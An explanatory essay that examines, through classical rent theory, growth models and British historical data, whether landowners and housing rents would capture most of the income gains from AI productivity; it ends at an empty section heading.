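# Whether land and housing rents would absorb most gains from AI productivity

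## The claim that landowners take the gains

Economists have argued since the early nineteenth century about who gets the extra income when an economy becomes more productive, and artificial intelligence has revived the argument. If AI raises total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of all measured inputs combined, the same workers, machines and land produce more. The income from that extra output could go to workers as higher wages, to the owners of AI companies or other businesses as profit, to consumers as lower prices, or to landowners.

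The argument that landowners take the gains starts from the fixed supply of land. Economists call an input whose quantity cannot increase a fixed factor, and land in central London is an example. When everything else becomes more plentiful, people bid more for the fixed factor, so its owners collect more without producing more. Most of what they collect is economic rent, which is payment beyond what is needed to keep something in use, because the land would still be there if its owner were paid nothing.

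The economist Tyler Cowen made this argument about AI in a 2023 Bloomberg column, *How AI Will Make Land More Valuable*. He reasoned that if intelligence becomes abundant, the other inputs to production, above all land, become relatively scarce. An August 2026 essay in Fair Observer compared AI to the railways and telegraphs of the nineteenth century, whose gains, according to the essay, also went to landowners. Both draw on a line of thought that runs from David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) to Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879).

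The claim that landowners take the gains can mean three different things. The local version is that when an industry prospers in one city, rents there rise and landlords take much of what the workers gained. The national version is that landowners as a group take most of a whole country's gain. The long-run version is that if machines come to do nearly all the work, nearly all income will go to the owners of land and natural resources, which machines cannot reproduce. Evidence for one version doesn't carry over to the others. Rents can rise sharply in San Francisco while landowners' share of American income barely changes, and a small national share today is weak evidence about an economy without human workers.

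These are all claims about incidence, which means who ends up with a gain or bears a cost, regardless of who first receives or pays it. For example, an engineer may get a raise and, a year later, be paying most of it to a landlord in higher rent.

### Ricardo's plots

Ricardo used "rent" more narrowly than most people do. When a farmer leases a farm with drains, fences and good buildings, part of what the farmer pays the landlord is a return on the money spent on those improvements. Ricardo counted only the rest as rent, the payment for what he called "the original and indestructible powers of the soil". The modern equivalent is land rent, the income a site earns for its location or natural qualities, apart from anything built on it.

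With the same labour and capital, and after feeding the labourers, one plot might yield 100 quarters of corn (a quarter is eight bushels) and a poorer one 90. While good land is plentiful, nobody pays for it, because a newcomer can always take another 100-quarter plot. Once the population grows and farmers have to start on the 90-quarter land, the better plot begins to earn a rent of 10 quarters. A farmer can keep 90 quarters by working the poorer plot for free, so any farmer would give up to 10 quarters to work the better one, and competition raises the rent to that amount.

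If people need still more corn and farmers turn to land that yields 80 quarters, the rent of the best plot rises to 20 and the 90-quarter plot starts to earn a rent of 10. Total produce rises from 190 quarters to 270, and total rent from 10 to 30. Landlords collect 20 of the additional 80 quarters without doing any work, but that is not most of the gain. Each farmer keeps 80 quarters instead of 90.

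Rent also arises when no new land is brought into use. Suppose a tenant spends £1,000 on a plot and gets 100 quarters of grain, then spends another £1,000 on the same plot and gets only 85 more. The landlord can demand the 15-quarter difference when the lease runs out, because the tenant has shown a willingness to accept 85 quarters for £1,000. This case is closer to that of a city, where builders add floors to sites already in use.

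In this theory rent results from high prices and never causes them. Ricardo wrote that "a rent is paid because corn is high". The theory also implies that some kinds of progress hurt landowners. If better farming lets the two best plots feed everyone, farmers abandon the 80-quarter land, the rent of the best plot falls from 20 to 10, and the 90-quarter plot earns no rent. Ricardo thought rent would recover only once the population had grown enough to need the worst land again, which might take a considerable period. He expected rent to climb in the long run, and this can be tested against two centuries of records. The possibility that progress lowers rent is awkward for Cowen's column, because its examples of what AI might bring include vertical farms, taller office buildings and more densely packed solar panels, all of which save land. Whether AI raises land rent depends on whether it adds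 more to the demand for sites than it takes away by letting people use them more intensively.

### George's city and George's machines

George applied the same reasoning about marginal land to towns. Progress and Poverty asks the reader to picture an endless savannah where every acre is equally good. The first settler stops anywhere and lives poorly despite the rich soil. A second settles alongside to have a neighbour, others follow, and soon there is a blacksmith, a school and a store. The first settler's land grows no more wheat than before, but someone living on it can now get far more of everything else. The village grows into a city like Chicago or San Francisco, and the settler sells building lots for prices that no improvement in fertility could have justified. George noted that much of San Francisco had been a sandy waste.

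The value is therefore in the location, and other people created it. George thought location a more important source of rent than the soil, and for AI it surely is, since AI companies pay to be near engineers, investors and customers. According to Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*, George predicted in an 1868 essay that the railway would enrich San Francisco's landowners while its tenants got only higher rents. In a later chapter, *The Persistence of Poverty Amid Advancing Wealth*, he has a hard-headed businessman predict that when a village grows into a great city, land values will rise but wages and interest will not. The businessman advises, "Go, get yourself a piece of ground, and hold possession."

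Capitalisation means that expected future rent or tax gets built into a property's sale price today. If everyone expects a city to boom, buyers bid up land prices before rents rise. The gain goes to whoever owned the land when the expectation formed, and later buyers pay a price that already includes it.

The national version of the claim needs a further step, because people moving between towns don't raise a country's population. George's *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth* supplies it by holding population fixed and adding labour-saving inventions. Suppose the worst land in use has a productiveness of 20, which just covers ordinary wages and interest and leaves no rent. Inventions then cut the labour and capital needed for any given output by a tenth, so land with a productiveness of 18 gives the return that land at 20 used to give. George argued that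 production would spread to this land because people always want more wealth and displaced workers will take jobs on any terms. Workers earn what they did before, rent rises by the difference between 18 and 20, and landowners get the whole benefit.

George saw that landowners' share of the gain depends on how much second-best land there is. The chapter includes the case where there is enough land of quality 19 to employ all the displaced labour and capital. The margin then stops at 19, and landowners get only about half of the gain. If there is too little land between 20 and 18, the margin falls below 18 and rent rises by more than the whole gain.

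Taken to its long-run extreme, the same argument holds that if inventions removed the need for labour altogether, the margin, wages and interest would all fall to zero and "rent would take everything". People without land would live on the charity of landowners. George's remedy was a land value tax, a recurring tax on the value of a site, excluding its buildings. It is the best-known form of land value capture, which covers any scheme by which government recovers part of the land value created by public works, planning permission or general growth.

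George's argument depends mainly on two premises. The first is that demand for land has no limit. George described a man who once fried his own bacon but, after becoming rich, has a town house filling a whole block, several country houses and a racing stud, and so uses at least a thousand times as much land as before. That may be true of some rich people, but economists can measure how much ordinary households' demand for space rises with income, and the analysis below depends heavily on the answer. The second premise is that workers have no bargaining power and gain nothing. Workers in rich countries now earn many times what they earned in 1879, so the strict form of that claim is wrong. Whether landowners take a large part of the gain is still an open question.

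### The other candidates

Historically, wages have competed with rent for economic gains. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* finds that the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers, falls toward zero in every standard model of automation once the automation is advanced enough. But people may keep paying for human service after machines can do the job. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. One coffee chain is thin evidence about a whole economy, but if human attention becomes the scarce resource, the gain goes to whoever supplies it.

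George's argument that landowners take the gains from machines covers only inventions in general use. He wrote that an inventor who can charge a high price because of a patent or monopoly keeps that part of the benefit, and that land values along a railway rise only as far as the railway cuts its charges. Likewise, an AI company that can hold its prices well above its costs leaves less for landlords to take.

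The gains may instead go to owners of other capital, such as chips, power stations, robots and factories. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), expect the owners of firms and machines to collect nearly all income after full automation, with the largest gains going to investors in private start-ups. They put natural resources at around 5% of world income and see few signs of a rebound. They agree with George about the final stage, when solar panels and robot factories have filled the world and the resource share presumably reaches 100%, but they think the share may stay low for a long time before then. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, also sees income moving from labour to capital, but he adds that spending on data centres is crowding out housing construction. Fewer new homes should mean higher rents on existing ones.

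Consumers gain when competition drives prices down toward costs, but landowners may gain too if people spend their savings from cheaper software on housing. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with one automated good and one good in fixed supply. In this model, the rent of the fixed good rises only if total spending on the automated good falls. If people respond to cheap AI services by buying so many more that they spend more on them overall, rent falls. Housing can also become relatively more expensive through the Baumol effect, which is unrelated to land. The relative price of things whose production improves slowly, such as houses, rises when other sectors improve fast.

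### Land, houses and the people who own them

Most households don't pay land rent separately. It is part of housing rent, which is what a tenant pays for both the building and the land under it. Land's share varies widely from place to place. *Does Georgism Work?*, a defence of George's ideas by Lars Doucet, an avowed follower, cites 70.9% as land's share of property values in San Francisco in 2020. Doucet found land on sale in a remote Nevada town for about half a cent per square foot, compared with $865 per square foot for a vacant lot in San Francisco. A rise in housing rent in San Francisco is therefore mostly a rise in land rent, while in a cheap town it may only reflect higher building costs.

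Trammell and Patel make a similar point about Kansas City and conclude that ordinary homes will do badly under automation. They argue that most of a house's value comes from the ageing building or from being near other people, and they note that the median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture. But the value of being near other people is what George meant by the value of land. So their disagreement with George is about whether that nearness will still be worth paying for when machines do the work.

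Homeowners are landowners too, and national accounts treat them as paying rent to themselves, called imputed rent. When rents in a city go up, resident owners are roughly protected because the value of their homes rises along with the cost of living there. Tenants and people who have yet to buy lose. By Trammell and Patel's figures, real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. In a country where many people own homes, some of the gains to landowners therefore go to fairly ordinary families.

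Rents can rise without landowners' share rising. George's chapter on persistent poverty reports that the rent of English farmland, measured in wheat, rose 14-fold in 500 years. George gives no figure for the harvest, and if it also grew 14-fold, landowners were taking the same fraction as before. Whether landowners take most of the gains depends on the absorbed share, which is the part of each extra dollar of income that goes to higher payments for land and existing housing.

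The share of AI gains that land would absorb is also not the same as land's average share of income, because the average measures where income goes now and the claim is about where additional income would go. Estimates of the average vary widely, though they do not measure quite the same thing. Trammell and Patel cite 5% for natural resources worldwide, while Doucet calculates that land income was about 21% of Australia's national income in 1999 and reports guesses as high as a third for the United States.

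### How much of a gain housing absorbs

A simple formula gives a rough answer for small changes. It needs a few numbers about behaviour. Income elasticity is the percentage rise in the housing people want when their income rises by 1%. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which they cut back when housing gets 1% dearer, taken here as a positive number. Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1%. Higher incomes push demand up, and the price then rises until people have cut back enough and builders have added enough for the two sides to match. That gives:

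```
price rise = (income elasticity × income growth)
             / (supply elasticity + price elasticity of demand)

absorbed share = housing's budget share × price rise / income growth
```

Suppose, purely for illustration, that households spend 30% of their income on housing, that the income elasticity is 0.8 and the price elasticity 0.6, and that AI raises everyone's income by 10%. If builders add nothing, the price rises by 8 / 0.6, or 13.3%. A household that earned $100 and paid $30 for housing now earns $110 and pays $34 for the same home. Housing has absorbed $4 of the extra $10. The share falls quickly once building responds:

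| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 22% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 15% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 9% |

In the bottom row, households still spend about 28% of their gain on housing, but most of that buys additional housing and pays for labour, materials and some sites. Only 9% goes to higher payments for existing housing. High spending on housing is therefore poor evidence on its own that landowners are absorbing the gain.

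Rents would absorb most of the gains only if their share exceeded 50%, and with these numbers it can't, even if nobody ever builds another home. Without new building, it would take an income elasticity above 1 (people would want to spend a growing fraction of their income on housing as they got richer), a price elasticity below 0.48, or a budget share above 37.5%. With a supply elasticity of 2, the income elasticity would have to be above 4.3, meaning that a 1% rise in income would increase housing demand by more than 4.3% if prices stayed the same.

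The formula covers homes but not offices, farmland or sites for data centres, so the total for land could be higher. It also assumes that the gain reaches households evenly. And it understates the effect in a single boom city, where newcomers add to the demand from residents whose pay has risen. That is a large part of why the local version of the claim is much easier to believe than the national one.

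If building stays frozen and the elasticities stay the same, housing costs grow faster than incomes, so housing's share of the budget rises. The share passes 37.5% once incomes have almost doubled, and from then on housing takes more than half of each further dollar. After a tenfold rise in incomes, it takes about 86% of each further dollar. With a supply elasticity of 2, the budget share falls instead, and after the same tenfold rise housing takes under 8% of each further dollar. In this example, the share stays constant at a supply elasticity of 1, rises below it and falls above it. Under the building freeze, housing would take all income after growth of about 37-fold, so people's behaviour would have to change before then. Claims about an economy that has grown that much need a model of production as well as of housing demand.

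## What growth models predict when AI does most of the work

The household formula took income growth as given. Predicting who would receive the income of an economy run by machines requires a model of production. In such a model, the most important factor for landowners is how easily other things can replace land. A developer who is short of land can build higher, a farmer can buy more fertiliser, and a household can spend its raise on a better kitchen instead of a bigger garden. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose land becomes 10% more expensive relative to everything else. If people respond by using about 10% less land relative to everything else, σ is about 1 and land's share of total spending stays the same. If they use only 5% less, σ is about 0.5 and land's share rises. If they use 20% less, σ is about 2 and the share falls.

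### How fast a fixed factor's share can rise

Suppose σ is the same at every size of economy, and that land stays fixed while machines, labour and know-how grow. Landowners' share of income then follows this rule:

```
land's share / everyone else's share
    is proportional to
(other effective inputs / land) ^ ((1 − σ) / σ)
```

"Effective" means that better technology counts as more of the input, so a robot that works twice as fast counts as two robots.

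If land starts with 5% of income, landowners get $5 for every $95 that goes to everyone else, and that 1-to-19 ratio has to rise 19-fold before they get half. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the other inputs have to grow 19-fold. At σ = 0.8 the exponent is 0.25, so they have to grow by a factor of 19⁴, or about 130,000. At σ = 1 the exponent is zero, so land's share never changes.

The rule also implies that when growth comes from the other inputs, landowners' share of each extra dollar equals their average share of income divided by σ.

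| σ | Landowners' cut of the first extra dollar | Growth in other inputs before land takes half of income | Growth in output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 cents | 19-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 6.3 cents | 130,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 5.6 cents | 320 billion-fold | 1 billion-fold |
| 1 | 5 cents | never | – |
| 2 | 2.5 cents | never (the share falls) | – |

At σ = 0.5, landowners take more than half of each extra dollar once output has grown fivefold, although their share of total output is then only 25%. At σ = 0.8, output has to grow about 4,000-fold before they take more than half.

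Rents rise in every row. At σ = 2, a hundredfold rise in output raises total land rent tenfold, but landowners' share of output falls from 5% to 0.5%.

The result also depends heavily on land's starting share. The 5% figure is for natural resources, and Trammell and Patel say in a footnote that the share is much higher if it includes urban land. If land started at the 21% that Doucet calculated for Australia, it would reach half of income after other inputs grew 3.8-fold at σ = 0.5, or 200-fold at σ = 0.8.

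How long this would take depends on the growth rate. At 2% a year, the other inputs would take about 150 years to grow 19-fold and about 600 years to grow 130,000-fold. In a simulation in Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, an economy that automates every task within 20 years settles at 18% annual growth. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the work people do.) At that rate, the same increases would take about 18 and 71 years.

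Land-saving inventions slow the rise in land's share because they count as extra effective land. If AI doubles what an acre can do while also doubling the supply of machines, the ratio of machines to effective land in the formula does not change. So when σ is below 1, the vertical farms and taller offices in Cowen's column would lower land's share.

Nobody can observe σ in an economy without workers, and it probably wouldn't stay constant over a 10,000-fold expansion. For example, adding the tenth floor to a building is much easier than adding the thousandth. The table is best read as showing how sensitive the answer is to σ.

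### When land's share stays at 5%

If σ is below 1, land's share of output eventually exceeds half, and land also limits how large output can grow. At σ = 0.5, output in the example can't exceed 20 times its starting level, however many machines there are. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek (2023) accept that a constraint like this would end rapid growth but doubt that it will do so in the foreseeable future. They point out that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface.

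If energy use grew 18% a year, it would increase five-thousandfold and reach the limit set by sunlight in about 50 years. Good sites would run short well before then, because collecting all the sunlight would mean covering the planet. At that rate the limit might be fairly close, though energy use could grow more slowly than output.

Trammell and Korinek concentrate on the middle case, σ = 1, in which land keeps a constant share. Machines make more machines in this economy, and land slows their growth but doesn't stop it. If technology improves enough to raise output by 1%, savers invest part of the additional output, so the stock of machines also grows by 1%. That raises output by another 0.95%, which funds more machines, and so on, until output has risen by 20% in total. In today's economy, where machines still need workers, capital's share is about a third, so the same steps add up to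 only about 1.5%.

Trammell and Korinek calculate that if land receives 5% of income, full automation raises capital's share from 33% to 95% and makes long-run growth more than ten times faster. Landowners gain a lot in absolute terms because rents grow as fast as output, but they receive only 5 cents of each extra dollar. The 62-percentage-point increase in capital's share comes from workers' share.

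Workers do badly in this model because land is fixed, even though landowners' share doesn't change. Savers keep adding machines until an additional one earns only the return they require, so better technology leads to more machines per acre instead of a higher return on each. A worker whom a machine can replace earns no more than the machine does, so wages stagnate. If land were not a constraint, any technical progress that made human labour more effective would raise wages.

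### Land as the last scarce input

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, gave an early version of the claim that the gains eventually go to landowners. In their model, machines are perfect substitutes for human workers. A new machine earns the going wage, but it also slightly increases the total supply of labour, which lowers the wage. The owners of the things that labour works with gain exactly what existing workers lose.

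In the short run those owners are capitalists. The extra return encourages them to build more factories and equipment. If everything production needs can be built, they keep building until the return is back to normal, and wages then recover. Human workers' share of income still falls toward zero, because machines do a growing fraction of the labour, but no worker is poorer than before.

Land interrupts this sequence because its supply can't increase when returns rise. As machine labour multiplies, people compete for sites and resources and drive up their price. The fixed supply eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the owners of these sites and resources, in Korinek and Stiglitz's words, "absorb all the rents".

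"Rents" here means economic rent, which excludes what machine owners need to replace worn-out equipment and to make saving worthwhile. When there are enormous numbers of machines, those payments can add up to most of the economy's income. Landowners in this model can therefore collect all of the surplus and still have a small share of income, as in the 5% case.

The same paper includes a version about housing in which land doesn't have to matter in production. Suppose workers' wages, measured in manufactured goods, stay the same while the owners of capital get much richer. Both groups want to live near the city centre, and the rich outbid the workers, who move to cheaper homes on the edge and spend longer commuting. AI has then made workers worse off without cutting their pay. Korinek and Stiglitz don't estimate how large this effect would be. It would depend on how much rich people care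 about living centrally and on how much more housing builders can fit near the centre. The supply elasticity in the household formula measures the second of these.

Korinek and Suh work out when wages decline. They rank tasks by how much computation each requires and let computers take over steadily harder ones. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as there are more machines per automated task than workers per human-only task. If there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this lasts until ten-elevenths of tasks are automated. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, while investment supplies more machines, which make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

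In the version without a fixed input, if computers take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it indefinitely. Korinek and Suh then add one fixed input, M (for minerals or matter), which also covers land, space and sunlight. It excludes chips and chip factories, which may be temporary bottlenecks but can be built. M receives 10% of income. With the same gradual automation, wages now peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

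The fixed input has this effect because it discourages investment. Each additional machine has less M to work with and so earns less. Savers stop adding machines when the return falls to 14% a year, of which 10 points cover wear and 4 compensate them for waiting. Automation continues anyway, so it outpaces investment however slowly it goes, provided that computers eventually come close to doing everything.

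Korinek and Suh assume that the input M receives 10% of income. They combine M with everything else at an elasticity of substitution of 1, which keeps that share constant, so their simulation can't show landowners taking a growing share of income. It does show that an input receiving a tenth of income can severely damage workers' prospects.

The landowners' position looks somewhat better after accounting for wear and tear. If workers' share is negligible by then, the owners of M get $10 of every $100 of output and the owners of machines get $90. But at these rates, about $64 of the $90 goes to replacing worn-out machines, leaving their owners with $26. The owners of M therefore get 28% of the $36 that people can spend without running down the capital stock, which is well above 10% but still well short of most.

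### Whether cheap AI leaves more money for land

These models treat output as a single good, so they can't say what happens to land if people respond to cheap AI by spending more on it. Song's model separates the two. People own a basic resource, which they can consume directly or turn into automated goods, and they also own shares of something in fixed supply, such as land. AI lowers the amount of the resource that each automated good uses up. Given the preferences that Song assumes, people always spend on the fixed good in proportion to what they spend on direct consumption, and this leads to an exact identity:

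```
total rent on the fixed good = (β / γ) × (M − qX)
```

M is the total supply of the basic resource, and qX (price times quantity) is how much of it goes into automated goods. β is the weight people place on the fixed good, and γ is the weight they place on direct consumption.

Suppose each person has 10 units of the resource and the two weights are equal. If automated goods use up 4 units, rent is 6 per person. AI then makes those goods much cheaper. If people buy only a few more of them, so that the goods use up 1 unit, rent rises to 9. If people buy so many more that the goods use up 7 units, rent falls to 3.

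Whether rent rises or falls depends on how quickly people tire of additional automated goods. Song calls this the curvature of demand and measures it as the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when consumption rises by 1%. Rent rises as automated goods get cheaper if the curvature is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. In Song's simulations, the price of the fixed good fell by 3.716 units at a curvature of 0.6, didn't change at 1, and rose by 7.131 at 1.8. For comparison, when each person has 10 units and the weights are equal, the price can never exceed 10.

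Abundance in one sector doesn't necessarily enrich the owners of what remains scarce. AI that does people's tax returns for free would probably leave them more money for other things, since they wouldn't want more tax returns. But people might buy more AI medical research or personalised entertainment as fast as the price falls, leaving no extra money to spend elsewhere. Trammell and Patel argue similarly that if spending on AI services levels off, wages can take a growing share of income, but if it keeps growing, the owners of AI take that share instead.

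The direction of the effect in Song's model is much more informative than its size, which depends on the weights chosen. In the example, rent couldn't rise above 10 units per person even if automated goods became free. At that limit, owners of the fixed good would receive half of all income, but only because the two weights are equal. If the weight on land were a ninth of the other weight, they would receive a tenth.

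Song names several limits of the model. It has only one fixed good, nobody can build more of that good or move to another city, and firms sell automated goods at cost. AI makes one kind of good cheaper without adding to the supply of the basic resource, so the model shows how an economy redirects its spending and leaves out overall growth. Song uses no data but suggests testing the identity on cities and industries, where rents should move in the opposite direction to total spending in the automated sector.

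### Whether competition hands robot profits to landowners

The Georgist economist Fred Foldvary, in *Land and Labor in a World of Robots*, reached a more definite conclusion without a formal model. He imagined an economy where robots build and service other robots and do most other work. The wealth goes first to the owners of robot companies, but then competitors enter, patents expire, and profits fall to a normal return on investment. Foldvary concluded that "the rent of land would soak up the gains" left after all costs, because workers no longer do the work and competition has eliminated the companies' excess profits.

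Foldvary is right about the surplus, for the reason Korinek and Stiglitz give. But competition lowers the return on each robot without reducing the number of robots. If the machines are worth ten times a year's output and earn a normal 5%, their owners collect half of national income. Foldvary's argument includes no estimate of the total value of the machines, so it isn't enough to determine whether landowners would get 5% or 95%.

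He also says little about customers, who may spend what they save on more robot-made goods, as in Song's model, instead of bidding against one another for sites.

Santens, in *The Land Dividend*, puts the popular version of the claim more strongly: "Wherever AI touches down, the land beneath it soars in value." But he also reports that at least 37 American states give tax exemptions to data centres, and that Virginia's exemption costs $1.6 billion a year. States would hardly need to offer these exemptions if data centres had few places to go. Because data centres can choose among many sites, most landowners can't charge them much more than the land would earn as pasture. Sites with a large power connection may be an exception.

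Foldvary acknowledged that if transport became so cheap that location stopped mattering, homes and businesses could scatter and their rents would be low. The wealth would then go to the owners of mines and oil and gas fields. This is a big exception, because most land rent in rich countries comes from location.

Trammell and Patel have low expectations for ordinary houses partly because of the same possibility. They add that such houses contribute nothing to making computers, robots or energy, and that a quadrillionaire might bid for the world's most beautiful beach but not for a home in Kansas City. Ownership of the firms they expect to gain instead is far more concentrated than ownership of homes. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock held by households, and the poorer half own 1%.

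Foldvary disagrees with Trammell and Patel less than it seems, since all three expect land to absorb most of the gains eventually. Foldvary doesn't say when, while Trammell and Patel expect it to take a long time. Under the share rule, that long wait implies either that σ is close to 1 or that the other inputs still have a very long way to grow.

They also start from different kinds of land. Trammell and Patel's 5% covers farmland, minerals and fuels, while Foldvary's rent comes mainly from location. In a footnote on urban land, Trammell and Patel concede that an automated economy might put a high value on the sites under business parks. They expect that value to disappear only if capital can move anywhere without cost. The value of these sites would therefore depend on whether robot factories benefit from being near each other, as human firms do. Trammell and Patel discuss proximity to people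 but say little about proximity to machines, suppliers and power lines, which could well keep its value.

### Replies to Trammell and Patel

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a lot, perhaps to 60% or 70%, but not that it will reach 100%. If people keep any advantage in some kind of work, labour's share can vanish only if capital grows without limit. For that to happen, the return on one more machine must stay above the return savers require, however many machines there already are. Albrecht gives land as an example of what would prevent this. If production needs land, the return on machines eventually falls too low and people stop accumulating them.

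Albrecht's model divides income only between workers and owners of capital, so whatever capital doesn't get goes to workers. If land is what stops accumulation, landowners would presumably get part of that share. In the 5% case above, landowners get 5% and workers get almost nothing, so his objection is less reassuring for workers than it first appears.

His other objection is that fast progress makes machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the processors used for AI lose 30% of their value each year. An investor who wants a 4% return has to earn about 34% a year on them, compared with about 14% on equipment that loses 10%. Investors will therefore buy fewer processors than a simple story about self-replicating robots suggests. The lower investment also helps keep land's share down, since land becomes scarce only when the other inputs multiply.

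Other replies address assumptions that growth models leave out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that the assumptions behind economic debates about AI often go unstated. One is that people will keep owning most capital. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay argued that AI systems may come to own most of it themselves, because they will understand new kinds of assets better than people do. That would also be a problem for landlords, whose income depends on the state continuing to enforce human claims to land.

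### When the owners of AI would take the gain

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that run AI. Any piece of work can be done by a person or by some amount of compute. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and feeding people are his examples. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes over all such work, and output becomes a simple sum:

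```
output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all human work)
```

In Restrepo's model, a worker's wage equals the value of the compute it would take to replace that worker, so it stays positive but stops growing with the economy. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, while a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. As compute grows toward that scale, workers' share of income falls toward zero and compute's share approaches 100%.

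Landowners get nothing in Restrepo's model because it contains no land. Restrepo sometimes treats compute as a bundle that includes energy, and the supply of that bundle grows without limit. But if the economy can't do without land, then under Restrepo's definition land is a bottleneck that nobody can automate, and its price has to rise without limit.

Land's share of income would then depend heavily on σ. Suppose land starts at 5% of income and the other inputs grow by a factor of 10³³, as compute does in Restrepo's figures. Under the share rule, land ends up with about 74% of income if σ is 0.95 and about 0.1% if σ is 1.05. No estimate of σ is likely to be precise enough to distinguish these values, so forecasts about the very distant economy can't settle whether compute or land gets the income.

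Over shorter periods, the result depends on whether compute itself is scarce. Song compares two cases. In the first, the stock of chips is fixed, but better software lets each chip do more, and people want only a certain quantity of AI services, so the chips' rent falls from 64.28 to almost zero. In the second, there is a hard limit on how many services the chips can deliver, and people want more than that, so rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. Owners of a fixed stock of chips therefore earn a lasting rent only if demand keeps exceeding what the chips can deliver. A chip shortage could produce such a rent for several years, until new factories open, but people can't add to the supply of land in the same way.

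Owners of AI models can also gain by keeping competitors out. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a market in which the first company to develop a costly innovation keeps a monopoly without needing a patent. Rivals stay out because they know the incumbent could cut its price to the cost of running the system, leaving them unable to recover their development costs. Where entry is open, companies spend so heavily to win that they compete away the expected profit in advance, though the few winners may still become extremely rich.

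Foldvary assumed that this kind of profit ends when the patents expire, but Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes that it lasts. Robots in the simulation earn a competitive return, while the owners of AI intellectual property collect a licence fee of about an eighth of output, two and a half times the 5% that natural resources earn. Wossnig regards this fee as a minimum. It could reach a quarter of output, and in the extreme approach half, if the owners' pricing power increases as AI becomes essential or if AI takes over whole jobs.

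These percentages are assumptions, and history gives some reason to doubt them. Trammell and Patel cite research finding that the developers of a new technology usually keep only a small part of the value it creates. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to the people who bought and sold the goods they carried, not to the railways' owners. If AI follows that pattern, the eighth is too high, and more of the gain reaches customers, who can spend it on land or anything else.

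Wossnig is mainly concerned with a country such as Britain that imports its AI. The licence fee goes abroad, and over time foreigners come to own about 70% of the country's capital. Money that leaves Britain this way can't raise home prices in Manchester, and is more likely to raise rents where the AI company's employees and shareholders live.

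## Two centuries of land and housing income

Growth models can't settle whether landowners take most of a nation's gain, because the answer depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured for a machine economy. National accounts do show who received the gains from earlier bursts of productivity. In Britain, which industrialised first and whose landlords Ricardo was writing about, land's share of income fell by about half between 1770 and 1860 and kept falling after that. If the national version of the claim were right, the share should have risen as factories spread.

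### Farm rent in Britain

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, divides British income from 1770 to 1913 between workers, landowners and the owners of capital. Allen calculates wages as the average wage times the number of workers, land rent as the rent per acre times the number of cultivated acres, and profit as the rest of GDP. Landowners received about 22% of national income in 1770 and about 10% in 1860.

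The economy grew roughly fivefold between 1770 and 1860. Landowners got £22 of every £100 of national income in 1770. By 1860 that £100 had become about £500, and they got £50. Their income had more than doubled, but they had taken only £28 of the extra £400, or 7%.

Most of the early gain went to business owners. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but the average real wage by only 12%, while capital's share of income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers caught up between 1840 and 1900, when output per worker rose by another 90% and real wages by 123%, returning labour's share to its starting level of about 60%.

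Clark (2010), in *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, disputes the first half of this account, finding that real wages grew faster than output per person even during the Industrial Revolution and that unskilled workers gained the most from modern growth until recently. Allen rejects the wage and output figures behind that conclusion. The two disagree about whether capitalists or workers gained first, but neither thinks landowners were the winners.

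Ricardo's theory fitted the decades just before he wrote fairly well. Clark (2002), in *Land rental values and the agrarian economy*, uses the rents of land owned by English charities and finds that income shifted rapidly from wages to landowners around 1600 and again around 1800. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars pushed up food prices around the time of the second shift.

*Agriculture, 1860–1914* (2008), a chapter in *The Cambridge Economic History of Modern Britain*, puts farm rents at about 7% of domestic income in the early 1850s and 2% by the First World War. *Taxable Rent, More than Enough* (Batt, 2011) quotes figures from Clark's book *A Farewell to Alms* that extend to 2000.

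| Date | Farm rent as a share of income | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 23% | Clark, in Batt |
| 1770 | 22% | Allen |
| Early 1850s | 7% | *Agriculture, 1860–1914* |
| 1860 | 10% | Allen |
| By the First World War | 2% | *Agriculture, 1860–1914* |
| 2000 | 0.2% | Clark, in Batt |

The two mid-century figures seem to differ partly because Allen uses Clark's rent series. That series estimates what land would have rented for in a competitive market, including tithes and taxes, but many tenants on old leases paid less.

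These figures cover farmland only. Allen counts income from housing as profit, so the ground rents of Manchester and London are part of capital's rising share. The decline in farm rent therefore overstates the decline in total land rent. Clark puts urban land rent at 4% of English national income in 2000. With farm rent included, the total is still about 4%, compared with 23% for farmland alone in 1760.

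### Why farm rent's share fell

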